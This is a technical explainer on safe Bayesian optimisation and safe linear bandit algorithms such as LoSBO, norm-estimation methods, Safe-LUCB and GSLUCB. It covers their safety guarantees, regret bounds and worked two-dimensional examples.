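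LoSBO still uses a GP to choose among the certified actions. A wrong kernel or multiplier can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the user can adjust both during the run. In the tests, LoSBO used a multiplier of 2 and had no safety violations. It also performed better than SafeOpt given the correct norm, probably because LoSBO's narrower intervals made its search less cautious.

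The method's safety depends entirely on L and E. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave users to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable in each case. In their experiments, they calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The absence of violations therefore confirms the proof but provides little evidence about the risk of choosing L badly. The sudden quadrotor crash described in the previous section illustrates this risk.

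Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a user would have to choose an E that the noise is very unlikely to exceed, and the guarantee would no longer be certain. Even when the noise has a known limit, a safe trial can cause a false alarm. If the true value is 0.02 above the threshold h and the noise can reach 0.1, the measurement may fall 0.08 below h and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this by setting E to twice the noise limit. Every newly certified action then has a true value of at least h + 0.1, so no measurement of it can fall below h.

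LoSBO has no guarantee that it will find a near-best action. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the GP intervals to enlarge the safe set, which LoSBO does not do. The researchers suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore some unusual functions, although they did not see this in their tests.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid, which limits it to problems with few parameters. A second variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. The safe set is a union of balls around the tried actions, so it can search each ball separately for the action with the highest upper bound. However, it does not look for expanders, so it could get stuck in the same way as Safe-UCB.

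### Noise limits from simulated samples

Most versions of SafeOpt assume sub-Gaussian noise of the same size at every action. But radar and lidar measurements, for example, can have larger outliers, and in controller tuning the noise often depends on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* removes the sub-Gaussian assumption and instead requires a noise distribution that a computer can sample from.

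In each round, the algorithm draws noise samples and takes the largest absolute value as its limit. Suppose the permitted probability of exceeding the limit is 10%, and the user wants 99.9% confidence that this holds in every round. With a single function, the first round needs 71 samples and round 100 needs 158. The samples are simulated, so they require no additional experiments. The algorithm then uses the limits to calculate the GP's confidence intervals.

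In one test, where the noise had heavy tails and grew with the value of the action, the new method stayed safe while a standard version of SafeOpt tried unsafe actions. The standard version assumed a noise level of only 0.00001, although the real scale was a fifth of the action's value, so the test does not separate the effect of heavy tails from that of greatly underestimating the noise. The new method still needs the correct RKHS norm.

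### Bounds from simulated functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither the norm bound nor the Lipschitz constant. The user models the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen component functions, with random weights. The algorithm draws many such sums and adjusts each one to fit the data, allowing for simulated noise. The lowest and highest values among the adjusted sums at each action become the confidence bounds. The component functions can include jumps, which a Lipschitz constant would rule out.

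The new assumption is that the real function follows the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the simulated functions are too smooth, the bounds will be too narrow, as with a wrong kernel. The researchers leave the effect of such errors to future work.

The basic version of the method needs many functions. In one example with 1,000 possible actions, it required 21,338, though only 41 affected the final bounds. A refined version counts the functions that affect the bounds and adjusts the sample size accordingly. It needed 674 functions for the final bounds and 1,877 in total.

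The safety guarantee applies to each round separately, so it is weaker than a guarantee that all rounds are safe together. The experiments permitted a 10% probability of failure per round. To guarantee a 95% probability that all 20 rounds are safe by adding up the risks, a user would have to reduce the permitted failure probability to 0.25% per round, which requires more samples and gives wider bounds.

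The researchers tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum upright. The method tuned two controller parameters in 20 trials, with limits on the angles of the arm and the pendulum. It greatly reduced the pendulum's oscillations without exceeding either limit.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep SafeOpt's norm-based intervals but estimate the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) developed an early version of this approach in *PACSBO*. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method adds a proof that the resulting optimisation is safe with high probability.

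Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, ranks them by norm, and takes a norm near the top as its bound. With the researchers' settings, it can discard almost 80 of the largest norms and still have 99% confidence that the bound is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. A neural network also estimates the norm, and the algorithm never sets the bound below this estimate, but the proof does not depend on the network.

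This method removes the need to guess the norm in advance but adds the assumption that the real function's norm is distributed like those of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a prior belief about the function, which departs from SafeOpt's original setting of a fixed, unknown function. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm for only two. The test functions were built much like the random functions, so the new assumption was probably close to true.

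The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the actions it has tried. Functions often change most sharply where they are unsafe, and a single norm for the whole range would make SafeOpt unnecessarily cautious elsewhere. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm improved the reward without a safety violation. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when its norm was too small, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when its norm was too large.

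Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without treating the function as random. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, calculate the smallest norm of any function that fits the measurements. This norm never exceeds the true one and approaches it as the grid becomes finer. For functions that are somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory describes how fast the gap closes, so the limit can be estimated. Suppose the squared norms are 60, 80 and 90 at grid spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The second increase is half the first, and continued halving would suggest a limit of 100 and therefore a norm of 10.

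This method assumes extra smoothness instead of a known norm, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel. It also requires noise-free measurements across the whole range, and all of them must be safe to take. These measurements are realistic when the function is a computer calculation, such as a control law that engineers want to approximate. The method does not provide a norm bound for the first trial on a patient or an unfamiliar machine.

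## How does Safe-LUCB choose safe actions?

Safe-LUCB first tries random actions from a small region that is safe for every possible value of the unknown vector μ. It then uses the observed losses to certify more actions as safe and chooses among them optimistically. Because Amani and colleagues assume a linear model, the user doesn't need to choose a kernel or set a Lipschitz constant, but must still supply a bound S on the length of μ. This bound serves the same purpose as SafeOpt's norm bound, since the length of μ is the RKHS norm of the loss under a linear kernel.

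### One unknown vector for loss and safety

An action x is a vector of d numbers from a known, convex action set. As before, its expected loss is μᵀx, it is safe if μᵀBx ≤ c, and Safe-LUCB observes only the noisy loss. (This B has nothing to do with the norm bound B of the earlier sections.)

The losses still provide information about safety because the constraint contains the same μ. The constraint value of x is the expected loss of Bx if that vector were played as an action, so a precise estimate of μ gives the constraint value of every action. Amani and colleagues have in mind problems such as pricing electricity, where demand affects both the cost of running a grid and the limits the grid must respect. If safety depended on a second, unrelated vector, the losses would provide no information about it, and the algorithm would also need to measure the constraint, as algorithms do in several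 later models.

One of the paper's simulations uses an instance small enough to work through by hand:

- μ = (0.9, 0.044)
- B has the rows (0.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.4)
- c = 0.9
- both coordinates of an action lie between −1 and 1.

The expected loss is 0.9x₁ + 0.044x₂. Multiplying out μᵀB turns the safety constraint into

0.6192x₁ + 1.6376x₂ ≤ 0.9.

About 77% of the square satisfies the constraint. The unsafe part runs along the top edge and is widest on the right. The loss is lowest at the corner (−1, −1), where it equals −0.944. The constraint value there is −0.6192 − 1.6376 = −2.2568, so the best action is safe with a slack of 0.9 + 2.2568 = 3.1568, which is the safety gap Δ. An algorithm that knew μ could choose this corner immediately, but Safe-LUCB must first establish that the corner is safe.

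### The initial safe region

Before the first trial, Safe-LUCB knows only that μ is no longer than S. An action is certainly safe if vᵀBx ≤ c for every vector v of length at most S. For a given x, the worst such v points in the same direction as Bx and has length S, which makes vᵀBx equal to S‖Bx‖. The initial safe region therefore contains the actions that satisfy

‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S.

If S = 1 in the two-dimensional instance, slightly more than the true length of μ (0.90), the region is an ellipse around zero that covers 21% of the square. It ends at about (−0.28, −0.28) along the diagonal towards the best action. The best action has ‖Bx‖ = 3.26, far above the limit of 0.9, because some vectors of length 1 would make it very unsafe.

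The initial safe region exists only because the action set contains zero. The constraint value at x = 0 is 0 for every μ, and c is positive, so zero is always safe. If both coordinates had to lie between 0.5 and 1, the smallest possible ‖Bx‖ would be 1.63, and Safe-LUCB would have no safe action to start with. Amani and colleagues also require zero to lie in the interior of the action set, so the initial region extends in every direction from zero, which matters for the exploration phase.

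If S is too small, even the first trials can be unsafe. With S = 0.5, the condition would be ‖Bx‖ ≤ 1.8, and Safe-LUCB would accept (0, 0.9), whose true constraint value is 1.47. An S that is too large slows learning. With S = 10, every action in the region would be at most a tenth as long as with S = 1, so the losses would be a tenth as large against the same noise. Safe-LUCB would then need about 100 times as many trials to reach the same accuracy as with S = 1.

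### Random exploration

For the first T′ rounds, Safe-LUCB draws actions at random from the initial region and records the losses. The user chooses T′ in advance. In the simulation of the two-dimensional instance, T′ is 1,054 out of 100,000 rounds.

Random actions vary in every direction, so they provide information about the whole of μ. An algorithm that instead always tried (0.4, 0), which is in the initial region, would learn that the first coordinate of μ is 0.9 but nothing about the second. It would know the expected loss of (1, 0) accurately but not whether that action is safe, because the action's constraint value is 0.62 if the second coordinate is 0.044, as it is here, but 1.08 if it is 0.3.

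Amani and colleagues draw the actions uniformly from the region. They also suggest using only vectors with ‖Bx‖ = ε, where ε is at most c/S and small enough for all these vectors to be in the action set. If B is invertible, this version picks a random unit vector z and tries εB⁻¹z. These actions lie on the edge of an ellipse, and longer actions produce larger losses relative to the noise. In two dimensions, a trial on the edge provides on average twice as much information, as measured by the matrix Aₜ below, as a trial drawn from the whole ellipse.

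### The confidence ellipsoid

From round T′ + 1 onwards, Safe-LUCB estimates μ by regularised least squares. It uses all earlier trials, including those from the exploration phase:

Aₜ = λI + Σ x xᵀ

μ̂ₜ = Aₜ⁻¹ Σ ℓ x.

The sums run over the actions x tried so far and their observed losses ℓ. The matrix Aₜ measures how much the trials have explored each direction. The positive number λ keeps Aₜ invertible when there are few trials, but it also shrinks the estimate towards zero.

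The confidence ellipsoid contains every vector v that is close enough to the estimate:

(v − μ̂ₜ)ᵀ Aₜ (v − μ̂ₜ) ≤ βₜ².

It is narrow in the directions that the trials have explored well and wide in the others. Its radius is

βₜ = R √(d log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S,

where R describes the size of the sub-Gaussian noise, L is now the greatest length of any action, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The first term allows for noise and the second for the pull towards zero.

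*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) derives the radius and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true vector in every round. The proof allows each action to depend on earlier results, which is essential because Safe-LUCB chooses its actions using the noisy losses it has already seen. Several earlier analyses were wrong because they overlooked this dependence.

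A conference reviewer of the paper by Amani and colleagues pointed out that the algorithm needs S, L and R as inputs. L follows from the action set, but S and R require prior knowledge of the system.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about loss

Safe-LUCB certifies an action only if it is safe for every vector in the ellipsoid. The largest constraint value over the ellipsoid has a closed form, so the test becomes

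μ̂ₜᵀBx + βₜ‖Bx‖* ≤ c, where ‖y‖* = √(yᵀ Aₜ⁻¹ y).

The first term is the estimated constraint value. The second is a safety margin, which is large if the trials have provided little information in the direction Bx. The action x = 0 always passes this test, so the certified safe set is never empty.

Among the certified actions, Safe-LUCB picks the one whose loss could be lowest for some vector in the ellipsoid. This means minimising

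μ̂ₜᵀx − βₜ‖x‖*.

It then observes the loss, updates the ellipsoid and repeats the procedure.

The table shows the two calculations for the two-dimensional instance after 100 exploration trials on the edge of the initial region. It uses S = 1 and the paper's settings R = 0.1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01. For simplicity, it assumes that the trials cover each direction exactly as much as expected and that the noise cancels out. The estimate is then (0.826, 0.007) and the radius is 1.45.

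| Action | True constraint value | Estimated value | Worst case | Certified? | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −2.26 | −2.00 | −0.40 | Yes | −1.53 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.62 | −0.51 | 0.35 | Yes | −1.24 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.52 | No | −1.23 |
| (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.37 | No | 0.42 |

Safe-LUCB would choose (−1, −1), which has the lowest possible loss of any action in the square and is also the best action. It would do so without having tried anything nearby, since all 100 trials were close to zero. SafeOpt would have had to reach it through neighbouring actions. Safe-LUCB can jump there because it assumes a linear model, and the jump may be unsafe if that assumption is wrong.

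The action (1, 0) is safe but not yet certified. Safe-LUCB has no counterpart to SafeOpt's expanders, so after the exploration phase it never tries an action in order to certify others. The certified set can still grow, but only as a by-product of trials chosen for their low possible loss. The regret therefore depends on how well the exploration phase has mapped the safe set.

The safety guarantee does not depend on T′. The exploration phase is safe if S is correct. In the second phase, every chosen action is safe as long as μ lies in all the ellipsoids. The whole run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

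The basic algorithm uses only the latest confidence ellipsoid, whose radius grows slowly with t, so an action certified as safe in one round may no longer be certified as safe in a later round. Amani and colleagues describe a variant that intersects all the ellipsoids so far, as SafeOpt does with its confidence intervals, so the certified set never shrinks.

### Why the optimistic choice is hard to compute

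The safety test defines a convex set, which optimisation software handles well. The difficulty comes from the optimism term −βₜ‖x‖*, which favours uncertain actions but makes the objective concave, so there can be several local minima.

For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the objective to minimise is 0.1x − 0.5|x|. A program that starts at 0.2 and moves downhill stops at x = 1, where the objective is −0.4, but the minimum is −0.6, at x = −1. In one dimension the program could check both ends, but a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the safety constraint adds a curved boundary. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023), in *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits*, note that computing the optimistic choice is NP-hard for general polytopes even without a safety constraint, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

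If the action set is a short list, Safe-LUCB avoids the difficulty by calculating the worst-case constraint value and the lowest possible loss for each action in turn. Amani and colleagues extend the algorithm to lists that change from round to round. This version requires each list to contain at least one action from the initial safe region, rather than requiring zero to be available.

### Replacing the ellipsoid with a polytope

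For larger action sets, Amani and colleagues adapt a method from Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*. They replace the ellipsoid with the region

‖Aₜ^(1/2) (v − μ̂ₜ)‖₁ ≤ βₜ√d,

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most √d times its ordinary length, so the new region contains the whole ellipsoid and is at least as likely to contain μ. In two dimensions it is a stretched diamond with four corners, and in d dimensions it has 2d corners.

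Safe-LUCB only needs to check the corners of the region. For a fixed v, finding the certified action with the lowest vᵀx is a convex problem. Any v in the region is a weighted average of the corners. If f(v) is the lowest value of vᵀx, then f(v) is at least the same weighted average of the values of f at the corners, so it cannot be below the smallest of those values. Safe-LUCB therefore solves one convex problem for each corner, or 60 per round in 30 dimensions, and takes the action with the lowest result.

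This widens the confidence region by a factor of √d, and the upper bound on the regret also grows by √d. In the version by Amani and colleagues, the safety margin increases by the same factor, so the certified set shrinks. In the example above, the action (0.6, 0) has a true constraint value of 0.37. Multiplying the margin by √2 raises its worst case from 0.82 to 1.04, so the action can no longer be certified as safe.

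Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this second drawback in a similar problem, where the algorithm also observes the constraint, by using the ℓ1 region only for the reward. The safety test was already convex, so it keeps the original ellipsoid. The same change would work for Safe-LUCB, because μ lies in the ellipsoid with the required probability whatever region the optimistic step uses.

Solving even 2d convex problems per round can be slow. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) points out that the norm in the safety margin gives each problem a conic constraint, and that these problems become numerically harder as the run goes on. The paper proposes an alternative for problems with a known safe action. It adds random noise to the estimates of both the reward and the constraints, solves a single problem in which the estimated safety constraints are linear, and then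 moves the solution towards the known safe action until it is certified safe. This method also relies on observing the constraint.

Safe-LUCB could save further computation by not recalculating its choice in every round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this idea on optimistic linear bandits without safety constraints, using a new estimate only when the determinant of Aₜ had grown by a fixed factor. In a two-dimensional experiment, this cut computation by a factor of about 350 and left the regret similar. Repeating an earlier choice would also be safe in Safe-LUCB, because an action certified by a valid ellipsoid remains safe. With λ = 1 and recalculation only when the determinant doubles, the two-dimensional instance would need at most 34 calculations in 100,000 rounds.

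## How much does safety cost Safe-LUCB?

The safety constraint's effect on Safe-LUCB's regret depends mainly on the safety gap, which is the slack in the constraint at the best safe action. Amani and colleagues proved that if the gap is positive and the user knows its size, cumulative regret over T rounds grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate as in linear bandits without a safety constraint. If the gap is zero or unknown, the proven bound grows like T^(2/3), which is much larger in long runs.

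### The safety gap

Let x⋆ be the best safe action. The safety gap is

Δ = c − μᵀBx⋆.

It is about 3.16 in the two-dimensional instance of the previous section.

If the action set is convex and the gap is positive, the constraint makes learning harder but does not change which action is best. Suppose an unsafe action y had a lower loss than x⋆. Because the loss is linear, a short step from x⋆ towards y would reduce it, and the slack at x⋆ would keep that step safe, so x⋆ would not be the best safe action. If the constraint rules out better actions, the best safe action lies exactly on the limit and the gap is zero, as would happen in a power grid whose cheapest operating point would overload a line.

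In a list of separate actions, the best safe action can have slack in the safety constraint even if an unsafe action has a lower loss, because there are no short steps from one to the other.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, note that work on safe Gaussian-process bandits also typically assumes some slack at the best action. "Safety gap" can also mean the slack at the action known to be safe from the start, as in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024). In Safe-LUCB that action is zero, and its slack is c.

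### Estimation error and the regret of safety

After the exploration phase, Safe-LUCB looks for the lowest loss that any certified action could have under any vector in the confidence ellipsoid. Let xₜ be the action it finds and μ̃ₜ the vector that gives this lowest loss. The regret of the round splits into two terms:

μᵀxₜ − μᵀx⋆ = (μᵀxₜ − μ̃ₜᵀxₜ) + (μ̃ₜᵀxₜ − μᵀx⋆).

The first term is the usual estimation error, the difference between the true loss of the chosen action and its optimistic estimate. Both μ and μ̃ₜ lie in the ellipsoid, so this term is at most 2βₜ‖xₜ‖*. It can be large when xₜ points in a poorly explored direction, but the trial then reveals a lot about that direction. Each trial multiplies the determinant of Aₜ by 1 + ‖xₜ‖*², and over the whole run it can grow only about as fast as T^d. The squares of ‖xₜ‖*, each capped at 1, therefore add up to at most about 2d log T. By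 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the capped values themselves add up to at most about √(2dT log T). Multiplying by 2β, which grows like √(log T), gives a total of order √T log T.

Amani and colleagues call the second term the regret of safety. Without a safety constraint, this term is never positive, because the algorithm considers the pair (μ, x⋆) and so the lowest loss it finds cannot exceed μᵀx⋆. The same holds with a constraint if Safe-LUCB has already certified x⋆ as safe. Otherwise, the lowest loss it finds may exceed μᵀx⋆, which makes the term positive.

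For example, suppose μ = (−0.5, 0.4), B swaps the two coordinates of an action, c = 0.25, and both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The loss is −0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂, and the constraint is 0.4x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.25. The best safe action is (1, 0.3), which has a loss of −0.38 and lies on the constraint's limit.

Now suppose the first coordinate of μ is known exactly, but the second is known only to be between 0.35 and 0.45. In the worst case, the constraint is 0.45x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.25, so with x₁ = 1, x₂ must be at least 0.4. The algorithm chooses (1, 0.4), whose loss could be as low as −0.5 + 0.35 × 0.4 = −0.36. Its true loss is −0.34. The estimation error is −0.34 + 0.36 = 0.02, and the regret of safety is −0.36 + 0.38 = 0.02. Half of the round's regret of 0.04 therefore comes from keeping a margin from the true constraint limit.

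### How random exploration reduces uncertainty in every direction

To limit the regret caused by the safety constraint, Safe-LUCB needs an accurate estimate of the constraint value of x⋆. Since x⋆ is unknown, the algorithm's random trials have to reduce the uncertainty in every direction.

The smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix Aₜ measures how much the trials have revealed about the least explored direction. For every vector y,

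‖y‖* ≤ ‖y‖ / √λmin(Aₜ),

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. Quadrupling it halves this limit on the uncertainty for every action at once.

Each random trial x adds the matrix xxᵀ to Aₜ. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the exploration distribution. After T′ trials, one would expect the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix to be around λ + λ₋T′. Amani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least

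λ + λ₋T′/2,

provided that T′ is at least t_δ = (8L²/λ₋) log(d/δ). The factor of one half allows for an unlucky draw of random actions, and the minimum length makes such a draw sufficiently unlikely to fall below even this lower value.

In the two-dimensional instance, with S = 1 and trials on the edge of the initial safe region, λ₋ is about 0.076. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum t_δ is less than 2,000 trials. After 2,000 trials, the expected smallest eigenvalue is about 150, and the guaranteed value is about 77. If the algorithm always tried the same action, the smallest eigenvalue would stay at 1 no matter how long it ran.

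Later trials can only increase the smallest eigenvalue, so the bound still holds in the second phase. Amani and colleagues do not try to prove that the eigenvalue increases further. A direct bound is difficult because the second-phase actions depend on earlier losses, and the optimistic rule may keep choosing similar actions.

### With a known positive gap, regret grows like √T

Safe-LUCB certifies x⋆ if its estimated constraint value plus the safety margin is at most c. The estimate can exceed the true value by at most one margin, βₜ‖Bx⋆‖*. The worst case is therefore at most two margins above the true value, c − Δ, and certification is guaranteed if

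2βₜ‖Bx⋆‖* ≤ Δ.

The length of Bx⋆ is at most ‖B‖L, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. Inserting the eigenvalue bound and solving for T′ gives

T′ ≥ 8L²‖B‖²β_T² / (λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋.

If T′ also meets the minimum t_δ, the best action is certified as safe throughout the second phase. The required T′ grows like log T, because β_T² does, so ten times as many rounds need only slightly more exploration.

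Expected losses lie between −1 and 1 in this model, so each exploration round costs at most 2. Theorem 2 of the paper adds this to the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R_T ≤ 2T′ + 2β_T √(2d(T − T′) log(2TL² / (d(λ₋T′ + 2λ)))).

The first part grows like log T and the second like √T log T. Lower bounds for linear bandits without a safety constraint imply that no algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. The safety constraint therefore does not change the long-run growth rate in this case, but it adds the exploration phase, which can take up much of a short run.

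One δ in the probability bounds the chance that the confidence ellipsoids fail to contain the true parameter, in which case the algorithm may choose unsafe actions. The other bounds the chance of an unlucky draw of exploration actions, which can only increase the regret.

The user needs only a positive lower bound on Δ, not its exact value, although a low bound lengthens the exploration phase. The structure of the problem sometimes gives such a bound. If B is the identity matrix, for instance, the constraint requires the expected loss to be at most c. The action zero has a loss of 0, so the best action has a loss of at most 0, and Δ is at least c.

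### With a zero or unknown gap, the bound grows like T^(2/3)

If Δ = 0, the true constraint value of the best action, x⋆, equals the limit. Any remaining uncertainty puts the worst-case value above the limit, so no amount of exploration guarantees that Safe-LUCB will certify x⋆. Amani and colleagues therefore consider the scaled-down action αx⋆, with α between 0 and 1, which belongs to the action set because the set is convex and contains zero.

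Let m = 2βₜ‖Bx⋆‖* be the two margins from the previous derivation. The worst-case constraint value of x⋆ is at most c + m. Constraint values shrink in proportion to the action, so Safe-LUCB can certify αx⋆ if α(c + m) ≤ c. The largest α that satisfies this inequality is

α = c / (c + m).

For example, if c = 0.9 and m = 0.1, then α = 0.9. If x⋆ has a loss of −0.8, the shortened action has a loss of −0.72.

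Because αx⋆ is certified, the optimistic loss that Safe-LUCB finds cannot be higher than αμᵀx⋆. The regret of safety is therefore at most

αμᵀx⋆ − μᵀx⋆ = (1 − α)|μᵀx⋆| ≤ m/c.

In the example, it is at most 0.08. The equality uses the fact that μᵀx⋆ is never positive, since the zero action is always available and has a loss of 0. The shortened action αx⋆ only shows that a reasonably good choice is available. The algorithm doesn't have to play it or even know which action it is.

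The eigenvalue bound makes m shrink like 1/√T′. Summing over the second phase adds a third part to the regret bound, which gives Theorem 3:

R_T ≤ (the bound in Theorem 2) + 2√2 ‖B‖Lβ_T (T − T′) / (c√(λ₋T′ + 2λ)).

This version requires only that T′ be at least t_δ. The probability is again at least 1 − 2δ.

A longer exploration phase increases the first part of the bound and reduces the third. Setting all constants to one and ignoring logarithms and the difference between T and T − T′ leaves

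T′ + T/√T′.

The derivative with respect to T′ is 1 − T/(2T′^(3/2)), which is zero at T′ = (T/2)^(2/3). There, T/√T′ equals 2T′, so the total is 3(T/2)^(2/3). The table compares this with √T.

| Rounds T | Exploration rounds T′ | Total cost | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 | 880 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 136,000 | 407,000 | 10,000 |

With a million rounds, exploring for only 1,000 would raise total regret from about 19,000 to about 33,000, and exploring for 100,000 would raise it to about 103,000. Average regret per round still approaches zero, but slowly. Halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when total regret grows as √T.

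The constants and logarithms change the best exploration length to

T₀ = (‖B‖Lβ_T T / (c√(2λ₋)))^(2/3),

or t_δ if that is larger. The total regret is then of order T^(2/3) log T. The user must know T in advance to calculate this value.

The derivation requires a convex action set that contains zero, because αx⋆ may not be available in a list of separate actions. If the best safe action in the list lies exactly on the limit, valid confidence bounds never certify it as safe, however many noisy trials are run, except in the borderline case where μ lies exactly on the edge of the ellipsoid. If that action's loss is −0.8 and the next-best safe action's loss is −0.5, Safe-LUCB would incur a regret of at least 0.3 in nearly every round, so its total regret would grow in proportion to T.

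T^(2/3) is an upper bound on Safe-LUCB's regret. Amani and colleagues left open whether another analysis or algorithm could improve the rate when the gap is zero. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes a more general theory of learning from indirect feedback, in which the worst-case rate is T^(2/3) if obtaining information can add a constant amount of regret per round, and √T if the added regret falls along with the estimation error. Safe-LUCB's exploration phase adds a constant amount per round, because its random actions do not improve as the estimate does. Later algorithms achieve √T without a known gap when they can also measure the constraint. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, and Pacchiano and colleagues extend this rate to Safe-LUCB's problem, but only in special cases.

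### The bounds applied to one problem

The two-dimensional instance illustrates the constants that the growth rates leave out. The table evaluates both theorems for 100,000 rounds, with exploration on the edge of the initial region. It uses S = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01 from the previous section, and L = √2, the length of the longest action in the square.

| | Known gap (3.16) | Gap treated as zero |
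|---|---|---|
| Exploration rounds | 1,110 | 12,900 |
| Bound on exploration regret | 2,200 | 25,800 |
| Bound on estimation error | 5,500 | 4,300 |
| Bound on regret of safety | 0 | 44,900 |
| Total | 7,700 | 75,000 |
| Average per round | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Playing the action zero in every round would be safe and give a regret of 0.944 per round, or 94,400 over 100,000 rounds. The guaranteed bound on regret is only slightly lower than this when the gap is treated as zero, and about a twelfth of it when the gap is known.

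The actual regret should be much lower than either total. The exploration actions are spread symmetrically around zero, so each adds 0.944 to the regret on average instead of 2. The true gap is also large, so the best action would be certified after 12,900 exploration rounds whether or not the user knew about the gap. The regret of safety would then be zero or negative. The user would still incur regret from the unnecessary exploration, about 12,200 instead of about 1,050.

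The gap formula alone requires about 250 exploration rounds in this instance. The figure of 1,110 comes from t_δ, the minimum number of rounds the eigenvalue bound requires. Both figures are conservative. If the trials cover all directions exactly as expected and the noise cancels out, as in the previous section's table, Safe-LUCB can certify the best action after 32 trials.

The exploration phase lengthens quickly as the gap shrinks, because the formula for its length contains 1/Δ². If the other constants stayed the same, a gap of 1 would require about 2,700 exploration rounds, a gap of 0.5 about 11,000, and a gap of 0.1 about 277,000, which is more than the whole run. When the gap is below about 0.46, treating it as zero gives a shorter exploration phase than using its true value.

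A tight initial safe region also makes exploration longer. For trials on the edge at ‖Bx‖ = c/S, λ₋ equals c²/(S²d‖B‖²). The main term in the required exploration length is then

8dL²‖B‖⁴S²β_T² / (c²Δ²).

Doubling S more than quadruples this term, because S also increases β_T. The term depends on the number of dimensions both directly and through β_T², so it can grow roughly with the square of the number of dimensions even if the other constants stay fixed.

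A conference reviewer of the paper by Amani and colleagues said it was unclear whether real applications would last long enough for the theoretical rates to matter, and that the quantities that determine T′ could be hard to calculate. For trials on the edge, λ₋ can be calculated from the formula above. The gap is harder to calculate because it depends on the unknown vector μ and the unknown best action.

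### GSLUCB: estimating the gap during exploration

Amani and colleagues proposed GSLUCB (generalised safe linear upper confidence bound), a variant for users who do not know the gap. It starts with the long exploration phase T₀ and shortens that phase if the data show that the gap is large enough.

After each random trial, GSLUCB calculates a lower confidence bound Δₜ on the gap. If Δₜ is positive, the algorithm puts it into the formula for a known gap to get a new exploration length; otherwise, the length remains T₀. Exploration ends once the current round exceeds this length, and no later than T₀. The second phase is the same as in Safe-LUCB.

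Suppose Δₜ is 1 in round 2,000. With the constants of the two-dimensional instance, the formula gives about 2,700 rounds, so exploration continues. If Δₜ has risen to 1.2 by round 2,500, the formula gives about 1,900, so exploration stops.

The difficult step is calculating Δₜ without knowing which action is best. A valid bound must hold for every action that could still be the best safe one. Suppose c = 1 and only two such actions remain, with constraint values of at most 0.3 and 0.7. The second action might be the best, so the lower bound on the gap is 0.3. If further trials rule out the second action, the lower bound rises to 0.7. Amani and colleagues give a method for calculating Δₜ when the action set is finite.

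The paper does not analyse GSLUCB's regret separately. Amani and colleagues argue that its worst-case regret matches that of Safe-LUCB with a zero gap, since exploration never lasts longer than T₀. GSLUCB should do better when the gap is large, because if Δₜ is a valid lower bound on the gap, the algorithm explores for at least as long as the true gap requires and can stop early with enough data to certify x⋆. However, the eigenvalue bound assumes an exploration length fixed in advance, whereas GSLUCB's depends on the observed losses, and a full proof would have to account for this.

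### The simulations

Amani and colleagues tested GSLUCB on lists of 15 actions with a positive safety gap. They compared it with Safe-LUCB given the true gap and with Safe-LUCB when it treated the gap as zero. They plotted regret per round over 100,000 rounds, averaged over 20 random realisations. GSLUCB performed nearly as well as the version that knew the gap, so it avoided most of the extra regret from not knowing the gap. The test did not cover larger or continuous action sets.

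The second simulation used the two-dimensional instance to examine the exploration phase. One version of Safe-LUCB explored for 1,054 rounds, close to the 1,110 in the calculation above. The other chose actions optimistically from the first round. Without the exploration phase, the algorithm had still not certified the best action as safe after 50,000 rounds, and its regret grew much faster.

The version without exploration failed even though the gap in this instance is large. Its trials were safe and had low possible losses, but they did not reduce the uncertainty about the constraint at (−1, −1) enough. The exploration phase added only about 1,000 to the regret, or 0.01 per round over the whole run. If it had reduced regret by 0.1 in each later round, it would have offset this addition within about 11,000 rounds.

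This result comes from a single problem, so it does not show how often optimism alone fails. Moradipari and colleagues later compared several safe algorithms on 30 random problems with four-dimensional actions, for 10,000 rounds each. They also found that a version without exploration generally had poor regret, because its choices did not expand the certified set enough.
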